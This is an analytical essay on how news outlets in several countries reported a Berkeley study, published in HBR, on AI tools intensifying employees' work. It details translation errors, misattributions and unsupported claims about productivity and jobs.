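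Tom's Hardware concentrated on where the pressure to do more began. It wrote that the pressure often came from the employees themselves, "which could be half the problem", and that employers might need rules to protect staff "from their own tendencies". This presents the employer as protecting staff from a problem it did little to cause. Tom's Hardware also treated the case as a lesson for companies that don't even explicitly encourage AI use, but the company in the study paid for the subscriptions, which employees could reasonably have taken as encouragement.

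ITPro presented AI itself as the cause. It opened by predicting that AI would make work "much more intense" in workplaces generally, and it treated the results as challenges for managers, though it mentioned that the company had not required anyone to use AI. EMARKETER also told marketers that employees had "leaned in" without a mandate, but it called adoption "mostly voluntary".

Landymore sided with the employees, writing that the study was "not looking good for the rank and file". The phrase suggests a divide between ordinary staff and their bosses, but Ranganathan and Ye do not compare people by rank, and product managers were among those who began writing code. Landymore accurately explained that adoption was voluntary and that many employees experimented eagerly. But he wrote of their breaks that AI "had managed to slowly infiltrate their free time", as if the software had acted without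 them.

Landymore went further in a later article, *AI Is Forcing Employees to Work Harder Than Ever*, which reported on ActivTrak's records of digital activity by more than 164,000 workers for 180 days before and after they started using AI. Such records can show that people became busier, but not that anything forced them to, and the Berkeley study gives reason to doubt the word "forcing" because the workers it studied used AI voluntarily. Futurism was still covering the subject in November, when Wilkins (2026) wrote about the length of the working day in *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day*.

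Information Age accused executives of failing to notice the problem. It cited Section's survey of 5,000 knowledge workers in the United States, Britain and Canada, which found that executives were "in the dark" about how AI was helping them and their staff. Ye had also warned that organisations may struggle to tell real productivity gains from a pace that people can't keep up. Wright told Australian business leaders that the academics wanted companies to "take the blinkers off".

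But the executives in Section's survey were wrong in the other direction. They thought that adoption was widespread and that their companies encouraged staff to experiment and build their own solutions, while the survey classed 97 per cent of workers as novices or experimenters. Many workers gave up on AI when they couldn't think of a use for it. Employees at the company in the Berkeley study kept finding new uses, and their managers risked mistaking overwork for success. An executive who acted on Section's survey would push people to use AI more, which could make that overwork worse. Section is also an AI consultancy, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that most people use AI badly.

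### Treadmills, ratchets and races

Landymore quoted the researchers' description of the self-reinforcing cycle in full, which let readers follow each step. Other writers used a metaphor instead. The phrase "productivity treadmill" has not turned up in English or Norwegian coverage of the study, but writers used similar phrases.

A forum post, TianPan.co's *UC Berkeley Study*, used the image of a treadmill to describe an engineering organisation that its writer claimed to lead. When teams shipped features 30 per cent faster, the product side of the business gave them 30 per cent more work, so "The treadmill got faster, not shorter." This matches the part of the Berkeley study in which the time saved disappeared, though the writer believed that it mirrored the study perfectly. With the extra work, the faster teams would finish no earlier than before, much as an engineer in the study reported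 working "the same amount or even more".

The treadmill image adds two things that the researchers did not report. The first is that people run without getting anywhere, whereas the employees in the study finished tasks and learned to do new ones, although nobody measured the value of the results. The second is that somebody sets the speed, as the product side did in the forum post by handing out work. This makes it seem that the solution is to find whoever is in control. In the researchers' cycle, however, employees add much of the work themselves, and the faster pace then becomes normal among colleagues.

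Writers had compared AI at work to a treadmill before the study appeared. Knowledge at Wharton, the online journal of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, described an "efficiency treadmill" in which workers lose skills as they rely on AI and come to feel they can't perform without it. Ranganathan and Ye also say that people came to rely on AI more, but they attribute this to a faster pace and to tools that let people attempt more, and they do not report any loss of skills.

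Gizmodo compared the intensification of work to a ratchet, which turns only one way. This is closer to Ye's remark that extra effort becomes the standard, because each increase makes it harder to go back. But the comparison is too strong as a general law, and the researchers' own advice assumes that a company can reverse the increases.

By May, the workplace site Allwork.Space was describing the change as a competition. In *AI Has Created A Workplace Arms Race*, Ascott (2026) wrote that workers "can't afford to opt out". In an arms race, people speed up because they fear that a rival will get ahead. Ranganathan and Ye describe a gentler process, in which people enjoy doing more and their colleagues get used to it. Fear of falling behind could well become the main reason later, especially where jobs are at risk, but that explanation is more Ascott's than theirs.

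### What became of the advice

The researchers' proposed "AI practice" was the part of the article most useful to managers, and ITPro summarised it without using the term or saying whether it would work. ITPro also told readers that "intentional pauses" would ensure that staff had a break, but the researchers meant them as checks before major decisions, which would not necessarily give staff any rest. The mistake is understandable because the article also describes people working through lunch.

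Tom's Hardware endorsed the advice and renamed it "AI codes of practice". It added practical details, such as sending prompts in batches and giving workers an hourly report on AI activity. The report is a reasonable way to apply the researchers' advice on batching updates. Tom's Hardware did not make clear which details were its own.

Landymore was the one who doubted the researchers' remedy. He wrote that they "optimistically suggest" stronger guidelines, and he thought the side effects of AI would be hard to manage. His doubt is fair, since Ranganathan and Ye report no trial of the remedy. But he mentioned only guidelines and structure, leaving out the pauses, the batching and the time for conversation, so his readers could not judge whether the remedy was optimistic.

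Information Age did not mention the AI practice. The closest thing to advice in its article was a warning from Frederik Anseel of UNSW Business School that companies should not concentrate on "easily measured outputs", because employees learn to look busy. By contrast, much of the extra work done by employees in the Berkeley study was invisible, and a manager who followed Anseel's advice would still need some way to notice it.

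## How the story reached other languages and countries

The story spread beyond English-speaking countries within about a day. ForkLog, a Russian-language cryptocurrency site with an English edition, published *Study Reveals AI Increases Employee Workload* (2026) at 14:34 Moscow time on 10 February. The article linked to HBR and can't have relied on Fortune's, which went online nearly seven hours later.

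Other journalists worked from earlier news reports. Several retold TechCrunch's *The first signs of burnout are coming from the people who embrace*, which used the phrase "burnout machines", and Fortune's Chinese edition published a licensed translation of Fortune's report. A report's source often explains its errors. Journalists working from HBR could misread the researchers, those working from TechCrunch could also repeat its emphasis, and anyone translating a translation could lose a name or change a number.

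### Three Russian accounts

ForkLog followed Ranganathan and Ye's article almost section by section. It reported that product managers and designers began writing code, that developers had to correct their colleagues' work, and that the company did not require anyone to use AI. It also wrote that the growing workload "can lead to" burnout, a more accurate warning than the one Entrepreneur published the same day.

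ForkLog did not name the researchers or their university, so readers had to follow the link to find out who they were. It described the research as a study by HBR and attributed the advice to "HBR experts". HBR published the article but did not carry out the research. The Indian technology site Digit made a related mistake by calling the work a Harvard study, as Tom's Hardware did.

The wording of ForkLog's English article suggests that it was translated from Russian. The researchers' advice on "sequencing" became advice on "consistency", and the Russian word *posledovatelnost* can mean either. The researchers described employees prompting AI while waiting for a file to load, but in ForkLog's version they did so "while uploading files", probably because Russian can use one word for loading and uploading. A workday with fewer natural pauses became a workday that was "less natural". ForkLog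 put several of these twice-translated sentences in quotation marks, although they mostly keep the researchers' meaning and not their exact words.

In March ForkLog covered ActivTrak's research under a very similar headline, *Study Reveals Increased Workload Following AI Adoption*. That research used records of digital activity at 1,111 companies, while the Berkeley study drew on interviews at one company. Someone who saw only the headlines could easily think ForkLog had reported the same study twice.

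Korus Consulting's *ИИ ускоряет работу, но кто за это платит* ("AI speeds up work, but who pays for it"), published on 20 February 2026, was a more original piece. The Russian consultancy summarised the study in a few paragraphs and then asked who gains when people do more. Freelancers paid by the job earn more if they work faster. Salaried employees who do more in the same hours usually get the same pay, with perhaps a bonus or promotion later, so the employer keeps most of the gain. Gizmodo had raised the same question a few days earlier, but Korus explained it better.

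Korus's advice is less convincing. It recommended that companies tie pay more closely to each person's contribution and the "density" of their work. But it had just said that freelancers, whose pay already depends on speed, accept an endless queue of tasks because idle time might cost them money. Paying employees in a similar way could give them a new reason to overwork. Korus also suggested letting employees choose between more money and more time off, which would avoid the problem for those who chose time off.

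Korus cited a Russian example, Choosy Recruitment, which in 2024 gave its staff an extra day off and let them choose which day of the week to take it. Colleagues covered for each other on urgent matters, and Korus reported that loyalty and engagement rose. The example isn't about AI, and Korus gave no figures for the firm's output. But the company did decide for itself how far work should extend, as Ranganathan and Ye want companies to do.

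Korus was less careful with the study itself. It wrote that employees stretched their work into the evening "or weekends", but Ranganathan and Ye mention only evenings and early mornings. Korus also presented a sensible interpretation of its own as the study's key conclusion, writing that AI makes tasks cheaper to perform but does not determine what happens to the time saved.

Around September 2026, the Russian advice site Lifehacker published Kopylova's (Копылова) *6 причин, почему ИИ заставляет нас работать больше* ("6 reasons why AI makes us work more"). She combined the Berkeley study with ActivTrak's and several surveys, and it is not always easy to tell which claim comes from which source. She wrote, for example, that team leaders in the study spent more time correcting colleagues' work. In the researchers' account, engineers did this, and the burden was striking partly because the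 company had not hired them to check designers' code, whereas checking the team's work is a normal part of a manager's job.

Kopylova also noted that the researchers had addressed their advice to companies, but told readers they could follow it without waiting for orders from above. She advised them to plan their breaks like pit stops in a race, take tasks one at a time and talk to people. Ranganathan and Ye also want individuals to adopt an "AI practice", but they argue that self-control is not enough, and an employee who takes breaks still has colleagues who are used to fast replies.

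Korus and Kopylova both wrongly credit Yale University alongside the University of California, and both say the company had more than 200 employees, where Ranganathan and Ye wrote "about 200". They are unlikely to have made the same two mistakes independently. Kopylova may have followed Korus, or both may have used another account. That account wasn't ForkLog, which names no university and gives the number correctly. Decrypt and crypto.jobs had also credited Yale, so that mistake could have come from the English-language cryptocurrency press, but no known article connects them to Korus.

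### A copied article in Romania

The Romanian site ITMania published what is essentially TechCrunch's article in Romanian. TechCrunch opened by saying that the most seductive story in American work culture is not that AI will take your job but that AI will save you from it. ITMania opens with the same two sentences, lightly altered. It then lists lawyers, consultants, writers, programmers and financial analysts, the same five occupations TechCrunch lists, in the same order. A Hacker News comment and the closing lines also follow TechCrunch. ITMania names HBR and Hacker News in its text but not TechCrunch.

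The translation is so literal that it gets a pronoun wrong. In the English phrase "save you from it", "it" clearly refers to the job. ITMania used *ea*, a feminine pronoun that can't refer to the Romanian phrase for a job but can refer to "artificial intelligence", so the sentence literally means that AI will save people from AI.

The mistake about the size of the company matters more, because it makes the study look more thorough than it was. TechCrunch described a "200-person tech company", and ITMania changed this to about twenty employees. This was probably a slip, since ITMania spells its numbers out and the Romanian for twenty, *douăzeci*, begins like the Romanian for two hundred, *două sute*. ITMania correctly reported more than forty interviews, which at a company of twenty would mean that the researchers interviewed everyone twice on average.

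The same mistake makes the findings look less interesting. A designer writing some code is a change in who does what at a company of 200 with separate engineering, product and design departments, but it is not unusual in a start-up of twenty, where there may be nobody else to do it. A Romanian reader could reasonably conclude that the study had only described how small start-ups normally work.

ITMania also wrote that nobody at the company was under pressure or received new targets. This goes too far, because many employees felt more pressure than before, even though the company did not require them to use AI.

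A Hacker News commenter cited by ITMania said that since their team had switched to working entirely with AI, expectations and stress had tripled while productivity had risen by about ten per cent. The commenter blamed managers who were pressing everyone to prove that the investment in AI was worthwhile. At the company in the study, the employees began the extra work themselves, so the commenter's account is close to the opposite, although ITMania introduced it as "the same experience".

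TechCrunch had said that the research was in progress, but ITMania left this out and called it "a recent study". ITMania kept the researchers' sentence about fatigue and burnout as a quotation, using the later and firmer of their two statements, which doesn't include the word "can".

### Norway and India

No report of the Berkeley study has turned up in Norwegian or Bulgarian, though a newsletter or local paper could easily have carried one. Norwegian readers did get a very similar story based on other research. *KI skal være til hjelp, men kan gjøre oss stresset og utbrent* ("AI is supposed to help, but can make us stressed and burnt out"; Eriksen, 2026) covered "AI burnout" on the science news site forskning.no on 15 November. Eriksen writes for the Danish site Videnskab.dk.

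Eriksen began with a Chinese study of 480 people who use AI tools daily at work. About half felt exhausted by dealing with AI, because they constantly had to check its facts or rephrase their requests. Søren Hauberg, a professor at the Technical University of Denmark, found this plausible. He compared AI's answers to those of a very vague philosopher at dinner, who uses big words and gives few concrete replies.

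The tiredness Eriksen described comes more from correcting AI, as in Workday's survey, than from taking on new tasks, as in Ranganathan and Ye's study. A reader comparing the Norwegian headline with Fortune's would have no reason to suspect this difference, because in both, AI is doing the opposite of what was promised.

In India, Madhyamam's *AI use at work may increase burnout and lower quality* cautiously used "may" in its headline and first sentence, but it wrongly explained how the workload grew. It reported that AI raised employers' expectations, that fewer workers finished tasks that had once needed more staff, and that those workers were then "assigned more responsibilities".

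Ranganathan and Ye wrote almost the reverse. Expectations of speed rose "not necessarily through explicit demands" but through what people saw their colleagues doing, and employees took on the extra tasks themselves. The word "necessarily" leaves room for some demands from managers, so Madhyamam's account is possible, but it replaced the researchers' main explanation with one they had played down. The researchers also did not report a smaller workforce. That claim may come from their remark that employees absorbed work that might once have justified another hire, but not hiring someone doesn't reduce the number of existing workers.

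Madhyamam made the same change in a smaller detail. It wrote that engineers helped non-coders who were "now expected to use AI tools", although nobody at the company had to use them. These changes might seem natural to someone who already believes that employers use new technology to extract more work, but they also change the remedy. Employers can reduce the work they assign, but they have to notice that staff are expanding their own jobs before they can address it.

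Madhyamam also reported that some users felt less able to innovate and solve problems on their own. It then quoted the engineer Siddhant Khare, who had argued in a blog post that turning to AI too often weakens learning. Neither point comes from the Berkeley study, but Madhyamam placed both between the study's findings and its recommendations, so readers would probably think these users were the study's participants.

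### Reading HBR in Germany and Canada

The German technology publisher heise drew on HBR for its article "Study: AI does not make work easier, but more intense". It kept the qualification, which most journalists dropped, that the findings were "interim results" of a study still in progress. It also gave the dates of the fieldwork and the approximate size of the company, and explained that the company provided AI tools without requiring their use. The headline is one of the few to use the researchers' own idea of intensity.

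Heise's article was less reliable on productivity and health. Its standfirst said that productivity "increased significantly", which no figure in the HBR article supports, though HBR's own standfirst had made a similar claim. On burnout, heise repeated the researchers' inconsistency by first presenting fatigue and burnout as threats, then listing "chronic fatigue and burnout" as health consequences; heise added the word "chronic". It also left out the engineers who had to correct their colleagues' code, so readers learned that people took on more work but not that some of it came from colleagues.

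The German marketing publisher OMR ran a more dramatic version. Its *Why AI is Increasing Workload Instead of Reducing It* (2026) described a "high-speed trap" and a "measurable intensification of work". "Measurable" implies that the researchers had figures for the effect, but they published none. The article is dated 1 January 2026, more than five weeks before HBR published the study. The date is probably a placeholder, but sorting the coverage by date would put OMR ahead of HBR.

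*Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, published by the Canadian recruitment site Isarta, gave more detail about the research method than either German report. It reported that the researchers had spent two days a week at the company from April to December 2025 and conducted about forty interviews. It named both researchers correctly and wrote that the intensification "can lead to" lower quality and burnout. It called them sociologists, which suits their methods but could mislead readers about their department, since both work at a business school.

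### TechCrunch's version in Ukraine and South Korea

Like ITMania, Ukraine's dev.ua and South Korea's DigitalToday relied on TechCrunch, and both named it as their source. The dev.ua article, *Employees burn out faster in companies that actively implement AI*, appeared on 10 February, the date DigitalToday gives for TechCrunch's report.

The Ukrainian headline compares companies that actively adopt AI with companies that don't, although Ranganathan and Ye studied only one company. The article's opening is milder, saying that companies that actively adopt AI risk ending up with exhausted workers.

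In its English version, dev.ua also reported that workers did not feel more productive, and gave as the reason that AI had made more possible for them, which makes little sense. ITMania's version of the passage says that employees simply started doing more because the tools made more seem achievable, which is close to what Ranganathan and Ye wrote. dev.ua seems to have put a "not" in the wrong clause, perhaps when translating from Ukrainian. This reversed a finding, since several participants had said they felt more productive.

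All three sites repeated the comment from Hacker News, and it came to seem more authoritative as they did. ITMania attributed it to a commenter on a forum. DigitalToday called it a reaction on Hacker News but cut the part about stress. The dev.ua article introduced the writer as "another IT professional at another tech company" straight after a programmer from the study, so readers could easily think the researchers had interviewed both. The comment gives one anonymous person's estimate of a ten per cent gain in output, the only such figure that some readers in these countries saw.

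DigitalToday quoted the researchers as warning that AI "is not supporting employees' work but is instead increasing fatigue and stress", but this quotation is not in the HBR article. DigitalToday may have put quotation marks around a summary. However, Ranganathan and Ye wrote that AI gave employees an "empowering cognitive boost", and DigitalToday itself reported at the end of its article that AI strengthened what employees could do. DigitalToday also turned the engineer's remark that people work "the same amount or even more" into a personal complaint about having to work longer.

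DigitalToday also added a country to its description of another study. Romanian and Korean articles that imitated TechCrunch's both cited a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) study, which found that AI saved workers only about three per cent of their time. DigitalToday said the study covered workplaces in the United States, but the economists, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, had used Danish data. Someone probably assumed that the NBER, an American organisation, had studied American workplaces.

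The three sites told readers that AI could exhaust them but left out Ranganathan and Ye's recommendations, which were pauses, batched notifications and time for conversation. ForkLog and heise, which drew on HBR, both summarised the advice.

### A missing surname in Moldova

Lisovoy (Лисовой) misnamed one of the researchers in *AI doesn’t reduce the workload of human employees*, an article for the Moldovan business newspaper Logos Press. He credited the study to Aruna Ranganathan and "Maggie Sinzi" and named The Insider as his source.

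The name probably passed through the Russian alphabet. Russian writers usually render the Chinese name Xingqi as Синци, which someone who did not know the original could transliterate as "Sinzi". Ye's surname is a single letter in Russian, Е, which is easy to omit. Her given name was then used as her surname, and the article refers to "Ranganathan and Sinzi". A reader who searched for other work by Sinzi would not find any.

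Lisovoy also called Ranganathan an assistant professor, while Counts, writing for the university, called her an associate professor. Russian academic ranks don't match American ones exactly, so this may be another effect of translation.

Despite the incorrect names, his report is among the better ones. It keeps the three forms of intensification in order and follows the self-reinforcing cycle step by step. It also correctly links the researchers' pauses to important decisions, whereas ITPro had mistaken the pauses for rest breaks. But it does not mention that employees used AI voluntarily or that the research was unfinished. Whether a report gets the names right is a poor guide to the accuracy of the rest.

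### The licensed translation in China

Fortune's Chinese edition was the slowest to carry the story, publishing *研究人员警告:在劳动力市场中,AI正产生与预期相反的效果* on 28 February, eighteen days after the original. It was also one of the safest versions, because it named the translator and printed Fortune's English text underneath, so a reader who knew both languages could check the translation.

The Chinese headline translates as "Researchers warn: in the labour market, AI is having the opposite of the expected effect". Fortune had written "workforce". "Labour market" suggests hiring, wages and unemployment, but the article is about people who already have jobs. The Chinese standfirst also says that employees' workload has increased greatly, while Fortune's caption said only that workers were taking on more tasks.

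In other places, the translation is more cautious than the original. Fortune claimed that "skyrocketing productivity" was already taking hold in corporate America, while Fortune China wrote that a productivity revolution and gains in efficiency had begun to appear there. The milder claim still lacks evidence but is easier to defend. The translator also kept Fortune's statement that the research was in progress and the word "could" in its claim about burnout.

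Fortune had reported 40 in-depth interviews, but Chinese coverage described them as in-depth interviews with 40 employees. Ranganathan and Ye may have interviewed some people more than once. The mistake is much smaller than ITMania's, but it also gives readers a false idea of how many people the researchers heard from.

The usual Chinese term for burnout, 职业倦怠, contains the word for "occupational". Fortune's "burning them out" is an ordinary English expression for wearing people down, but the usual Chinese translation turned it into something closer to the syndrome that the WHO defines. ITMania used a similar Romanian expression, *epuizare profesională*. Translators had little choice, but the technical-sounding wording makes it easier to forget that the researchers had not measured any syndrome.

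Advice from Josh Cardoz, an outside commentator, became stronger in Chinese translation. He had told Fortune that companies should lift up the employees who already make the most of AI. In the Chinese version, he says companies should formally commend those who have used AI to become more efficient.

### Local evidence and national differences

Few reporters added anything about their own countries. Among those who did, Korus included the four-day week at Choosy Recruitment, and Kopylova opened with Russian surveys in which 53 per cent of employers paid attention to applicants' AI skills but only 2 per cent required them, and about one in five was prepared to pay more for them. These figures suggest that employees in Russia may have a financial reason to use AI, but they don't show whether using it makes work more intense.

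Hauberg, in Eriksen's article, comes closest to being a local expert, but he was commenting on the Chinese research. The Ukrainian site linked to an earlier article in which a psychologist discussed "labor intensification" and burnout, almost exactly the researchers' subject, but did not use that material in its report. Lisovoy ended with figures on AI use by American employees. Fortune China kept the two American commentators from the original and added no Chinese one. Readers can't learn from these reports whether a programmer in Chișinău or Seoul works as the employees in the study did, and differences in labour law, pay or overtime habits could well matter.

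| Country | Report | Headline or main claim, in English | Date in 2026 | Source it names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | ForkLog | Study reveals AI increases employee workload | 10 February | HBR |
| Russia | Korus Consulting | AI speeds up work, but who pays for it | 20 February | HBR |
| Russia | Kopylova | 6 reasons why AI makes us work more | Around September | HBR, ActivTrak and others |
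| Romania | ITMania | Companies risk becoming burnout factories | – | HBR |
| India | Madhyamam | AI use at work may increase burnout and lower quality | – | HBR |
| Germany | heise | AI does not make work easier, but more intense | – | HBR |
| Germany | OMR | Why AI is increasing workload instead of reducing it | 1 January, in error | HBR |
| Canada | Isarta | Does AI reduce work… or increase pressure? | – | HBR |
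| Ukraine | dev.ua | Employees burn out faster in companies that actively implement AI | 10 February | TechCrunch |
| South Korea | DigitalToday | Adopting AI accelerates burnout | – | TechCrunch |
| Moldova | Lisovoy | AI doesn't reduce the workload of human employees | – | The Insider |
| China | Fortune China | AI is having the opposite of the expected effect | 28 February | Fortune |

In the table, German and Russian reports emphasise workload, while Ukrainian, Romanian and Korean reports emphasise burnout. The reporters' sources explain this difference better than national attitudes do. The three reports that lead most strongly with burnout all derive from TechCrunch, whose headline was about burnout. Most of those that derive from HBR lead with workload, pace or intensity, as HBR's headline did. Madhyamam names HBR but puts burnout first, though its account differs so much from the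 original that it may have had another source as well. The phrase about "burnout machines" also persisted in altered forms. ITMania changed the machines to factories, and in August Jacobs (2026) used "factories of burnt-out people" in the Swedish headline of *AI skulle spara tid*.

One report is too little to show how a country's media covered the study. The Bosnian edition of Forbes and the Japanese site Gigazine, for example, found more hopeful news in it, but that shows only what two editors chose to report. Russia is the only country here with three reports, and all three present the research as HBR's. ForkLog attributes the study to the magazine, Korus calls it "the HBR study" and Kopylova credits a team of HBR experts. This isn't only a Russian habit, since a famous magazine's name is easier to remember than two researchers' names in any language, and Digit and Tom's Hardware credited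 Harvard too.

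## Reports that read the study as good news about productivity and jobs

Most journalists treated Ranganathan and Ye's article as a warning, but a few found good news in it. The Bosnian edition of Forbes took the study as evidence that AI raises productivity rather than replacing workers. Gigazine went further and wrote in an English headline that AI will create more jobs. The second claim does not follow from the first, because a company can get more out of its staff without dismissing anyone and still have no reason to hire.

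Gigazine's headline may be a mistranslation. The site publishes mainly in Japanese, and the everyday Japanese word *shigoto* can mean either work or a job. A sentence saying that AI gives people more work could therefore have been translated as saying that AI creates more jobs.

### Killing jobs and overloading them

English has a milder version of the same problem, because "job" can mean either a post that someone holds or the work that goes with it. ContentGrip, a site for marketers, uses the first meaning and then the second in its headline *AI isn't killing jobs, it's overloading them*. The article supports its claim about overload with the study's account of tasks filling lunch breaks and evenings. It offers no evidence that AI isn't killing jobs, and has no figures on layoffs, hiring or the number of people any company employs.

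The rest of ContentGrip's article is fairly gloomy. It warns of "early signs of burnout" and repeats the Hacker News comment about tripled stress that had already spread from TechCrunch to outlets in Romania, Ukraine and South Korea. It also tells managers not to turn every efficiency gain into more deliverables, which is sensible and close to what the researchers wanted. But ContentGrip was too quick to clear the company's managers when it wrote that the extra work "wasn't a case of poor management". Ranganathan and Ye did not assess the managers, and they argued that companies should set limits that this one apparently lacked.

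Ricardo Vargas, a project management specialist, made a similar argument on Instagram in April. Vargas (2026) said people asked him almost daily whether AI would make jobs disappear, and that according to new research the answer, "at least for now", was no. He was passing on an article from the American edition of Forbes, and cited the Berkeley study and data from ActivTrak. He concluded that the real challenge was adapting to more intense work, not job loss.

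Neither source can support that conclusion. The data came from ActivTrak's *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026), a press release about more than 443 million hours of activity on work computers. Such records show what people do while they have a job. If an employer introduced AI and dismissed someone a month later, that person would stop producing records and would probably drop out of any comparison of the same workers before and after. ActivTrak could have found the same increase in pace at companies that were cutting staff, because the people who remain after layoffs are often busier.

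Ranganathan and Ye's study has a similar gap. They observed and interviewed people who worked at the company, some of whom were using AI to do things they would previously have outsourced. The researchers could see these employees' jobs expand without meeting any contractors who lost work as a result.

### Productivity that people felt

Forbes Bosnia's claim about productivity is easier to defend than Gigazine's about jobs, because several employees said they felt more productive and HBR referred to a surge in its standfirst. ITPro worded this most carefully, writing in its standfirst that "workers report productivity gains", which makes clear that the judgement was the workers' own.

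EMARKETER was much more confident. Straight after summarising the Berkeley study, it told marketers that AI's productivity gains are "real—and broad". Its evidence came from a separate survey of full-time desk workers in the United States by the accounting and advisory firm EisnerAmper. In response, 46.5 per cent said AI tools made them somewhat more productive, 30.6 per cent said much more productive, 20.4 per cent saw no change and 1.9 per cent said less productive. EMARKETER calculated that workers reporting a gain outnumbered those reporting a loss by roughly 40 to 1.

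The survey is decent evidence that most users believe AI has made them more productive, but poor evidence that it has. The ratio of 40 to 1 compares numbers of people and doesn't measure how much more any of them produced. People can also be wrong about their own speed, as in the experiment where developers felt faster with AI but took longer. ContentGrip also cited that experiment, right after writing that the productivity gains in the Berkeley study "may be real".

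Even an accurate count of finished tasks would not show whether productivity rose, because the amount of work was changing too. A hypothetical designer who used to finish three prototypes in a 40-hour week and now finishes four has raised her output by a third. But if she also works four hours in the evenings, and an engineer spends another four correcting her code, the four prototypes take 48 hours and output per hour has risen by only about 11 per cent. A few more hours of correction would erase the gain, though she might still sincerely feel that she was getting far more done. Ranganathan and Ye saw both the evening prompts and the engineers' corrections, but published no hours for either.

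Ye told Counts that when employees take on more and move faster, it "can look like the productivity promise being realized", but that an apparent short-term boost can become harder to sustain. An editor who wrote in February that AI raises productivity was reporting what Ye regarded as an early effect.

EMARKETER kept much of this warning. It explained that quick turnarounds raise how much output others expect, and that strain can go unnoticed when the extra effort is voluntary and often rewarding. Its advice was also more specific than most. It suggested a 24-hour hold between an AI-generated campaign draft and final approval, and it told marketing chiefs to measure workload alongside output, which would give a company the numbers that the Berkeley article lacks. EMARKETER's account of the risk was reasonable, but it also made a claim about productivity that the study had not established.

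### Why more work per person need not mean more jobs

The number of people a company needs depends on how much work it has and how much each person does. Ranganathan and Ye described the second. When each person does more, a company needs fewer people for the same total amount of work, and employment grows only if that total grows faster than the work per person.

The outcomes can differ widely. In an invented example, a software firm has ten employees who each work 40 hours a week and need four hours per task, so the firm finishes 100 tasks a week. Then AI cuts the time per task to three hours, and the employees start working 42 hours because they send prompts in the evening. Each now finishes 14 tasks a week instead of ten. The number of employees the firm needs depends on how many tasks its customers will pay for.

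| Tasks customers will pay for each week (invented) | Employees needed | Change in jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 112 | 8 | 2 fewer |
| 140 | 10 | None |
| 210 | 15 | 5 more |

With 112 tasks a week, the firm sells 12 per cent more than before and still needs two fewer people. The employees are equally busy in all three cases, so a researcher who interviewed them would hear the same stories about a faster pace and a longer day whether the firm was about to dismiss two people or hire five.

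The HBR article doesn't show which case the company in the study resembles. Ranganathan and Ye give its size only once, as about 200 people, so readers can't tell whether it grew or shrank between April and December. They don't say whether it laid anyone off, and they don't describe its sales. Much of the new work they saw began with employees who wanted to try something, and it's unclear whether any customer wanted the result.

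The researchers make only one remark that touches on hiring, which is that workers absorbed tasks that might have justified another post. It counts somewhat against Gigazine's reading. If this happened often, the company employed fewer people than it would have without AI, even though nobody lost a job. This kind of loss is very hard to see because people who are never hired don't appear in layoff counts and can't complain to a reporter, and the manager who would have hired them may not think of it as a decision not to hire.

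The remark is not strong evidence of lost jobs either, because saying that work "might have justified" hiring doesn't show that anyone cancelled a vacancy. The extra work could also lead to hiring. Engineers who spend their days fixing colleagues' code may persuade the company to hire another engineer, and a rough prototype that a designer would never have built without AI may become a product that needs a whole team. Ranganathan and Ye describe conditions that could lead to both outcomes, but they don't report that either occurred.

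Optimists about AI and employment usually apply a version of this last possibility to the whole economy. If AI makes software or legal advice much cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that firms need additional staff. This is a reasonable argument, similar to the one about steam engines and coal that Tech Brew used to explain why workloads grow. But the coal argument only required total consumption to rise, whereas employment grows only if demand rises by more than output per worker, which longer working days increase further. Whether demand will rise that much depends on customers, so it can't be determined from eight months inside one firm.

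### Research that did ask about employment

Better evidence on jobs was available within two weeks of the HBR article. On 20 February, the technology publisher TechForge (2026) reported on a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper based on responses from nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Economists at Macquarie University and at central banks in the United States, Britain and Germany wrote the paper. More than 90 per cent of firms reported that AI had not measurably changed their headcount over the previous three years.

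This is far better evidence than the Berkeley study could provide for Forbes Bosnia's view that AI was not replacing workers. It is equally good evidence against Gigazine's headline, because firms that reported no change had not added jobs either. But executives may not have counted people they never hired, and TechForge itself attributed the small effects to the early phases of deployment, so the survey is a weak guide to what happens once firms use AI heavily.

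MIT News notes a Forbes article about a more encouraging study, co-authored by Lawrence Schmidt, which linked greater use of AI to growth in both employment and sales. Gigazine's headline depends on this pattern, in which sales rise fast enough for firms to hire more people. But it is hard to know which came first. A firm that is already growing has more money for new software and more reason to recruit, so it may use more AI and hire more people without the AI having caused the hiring. The article also linked the growth to certain roles in which workers concentrate on higher-value tasks. Some employees in the Berkeley study, such as the engineers who tidied up other people's code, seem to have moved toward lower-value work.

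Bosnian readers got another hopeful headline in December. *WEF* (2026), an agency report carried by the public broadcaster Federalna, said that AI would create a net 89 million jobs worldwide by 2032, according to the World Economic Forum. The figure is a forecast rather than a count of jobs. It subtracts the 128 million jobs that employers expect to disappear over the next six years from the 217 million they expect to appear. Federalna credited all 89 million to AI, but it also described AI as the largest of several trends and named the energy transition as a source of growth, so some of the jobs probably have other causes.

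In any case, the details of the forecast fit the Berkeley study badly. In absolute numbers, the forum expects the most growth among farm workers, builders, nurses and others whose work is physical. It expects a marked decline in some digital occupations, including web developers and software testers. So even if the forecast proves right, most of the new jobs will not come from overloaded technology companies hiring more staff. A programmer who read that AI had created more work and concluded that there would be more programming jobs would be expecting nearly the opposite of what employers expect.

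A Serbian report from September distinguished the number of jobs from their quality, which ContentGrip's headline had run together. *Veštačka inteligencija menja radna mesta i saradnju među zaposlenima* (2026) ("Artificial intelligence is changing jobs and cooperation among employees") summarised an analysis by the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, which had found no evidence so far that AI was eliminating jobs on a mass scale but warned of large changes in job quality and in how much autonomy employees have. Ranganathan and Ye's study belongs with the warning about quality. It can be relevant there without counting jobs, because a designer's job can change a great deal while the company still employs one designer.

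### What the hopeful reports got right

The study supported some of the optimistic coverage. Nobody required these employees to use AI, many of them found it rewarding to do more, and product managers and designers learned to do work they previously had to ask others to do. Reports that began with burnout gave readers little idea of why anyone at the company would have kept working this way.

Careful readers of the original could get a similar impression. A March 2026 note on Writing, Rhetoric, and AI (2026), the site for Steven D. Krause's course at Eastern Michigan University, described Ranganathan and Ye as presenting their findings in "generally upbeat and positive tones" while advising caution to organisations that hope for more productivity. That fairly describes much of the HBR article, which is hard to recognise in Entrepreneur's version, where burnout had already cancelled the gains.

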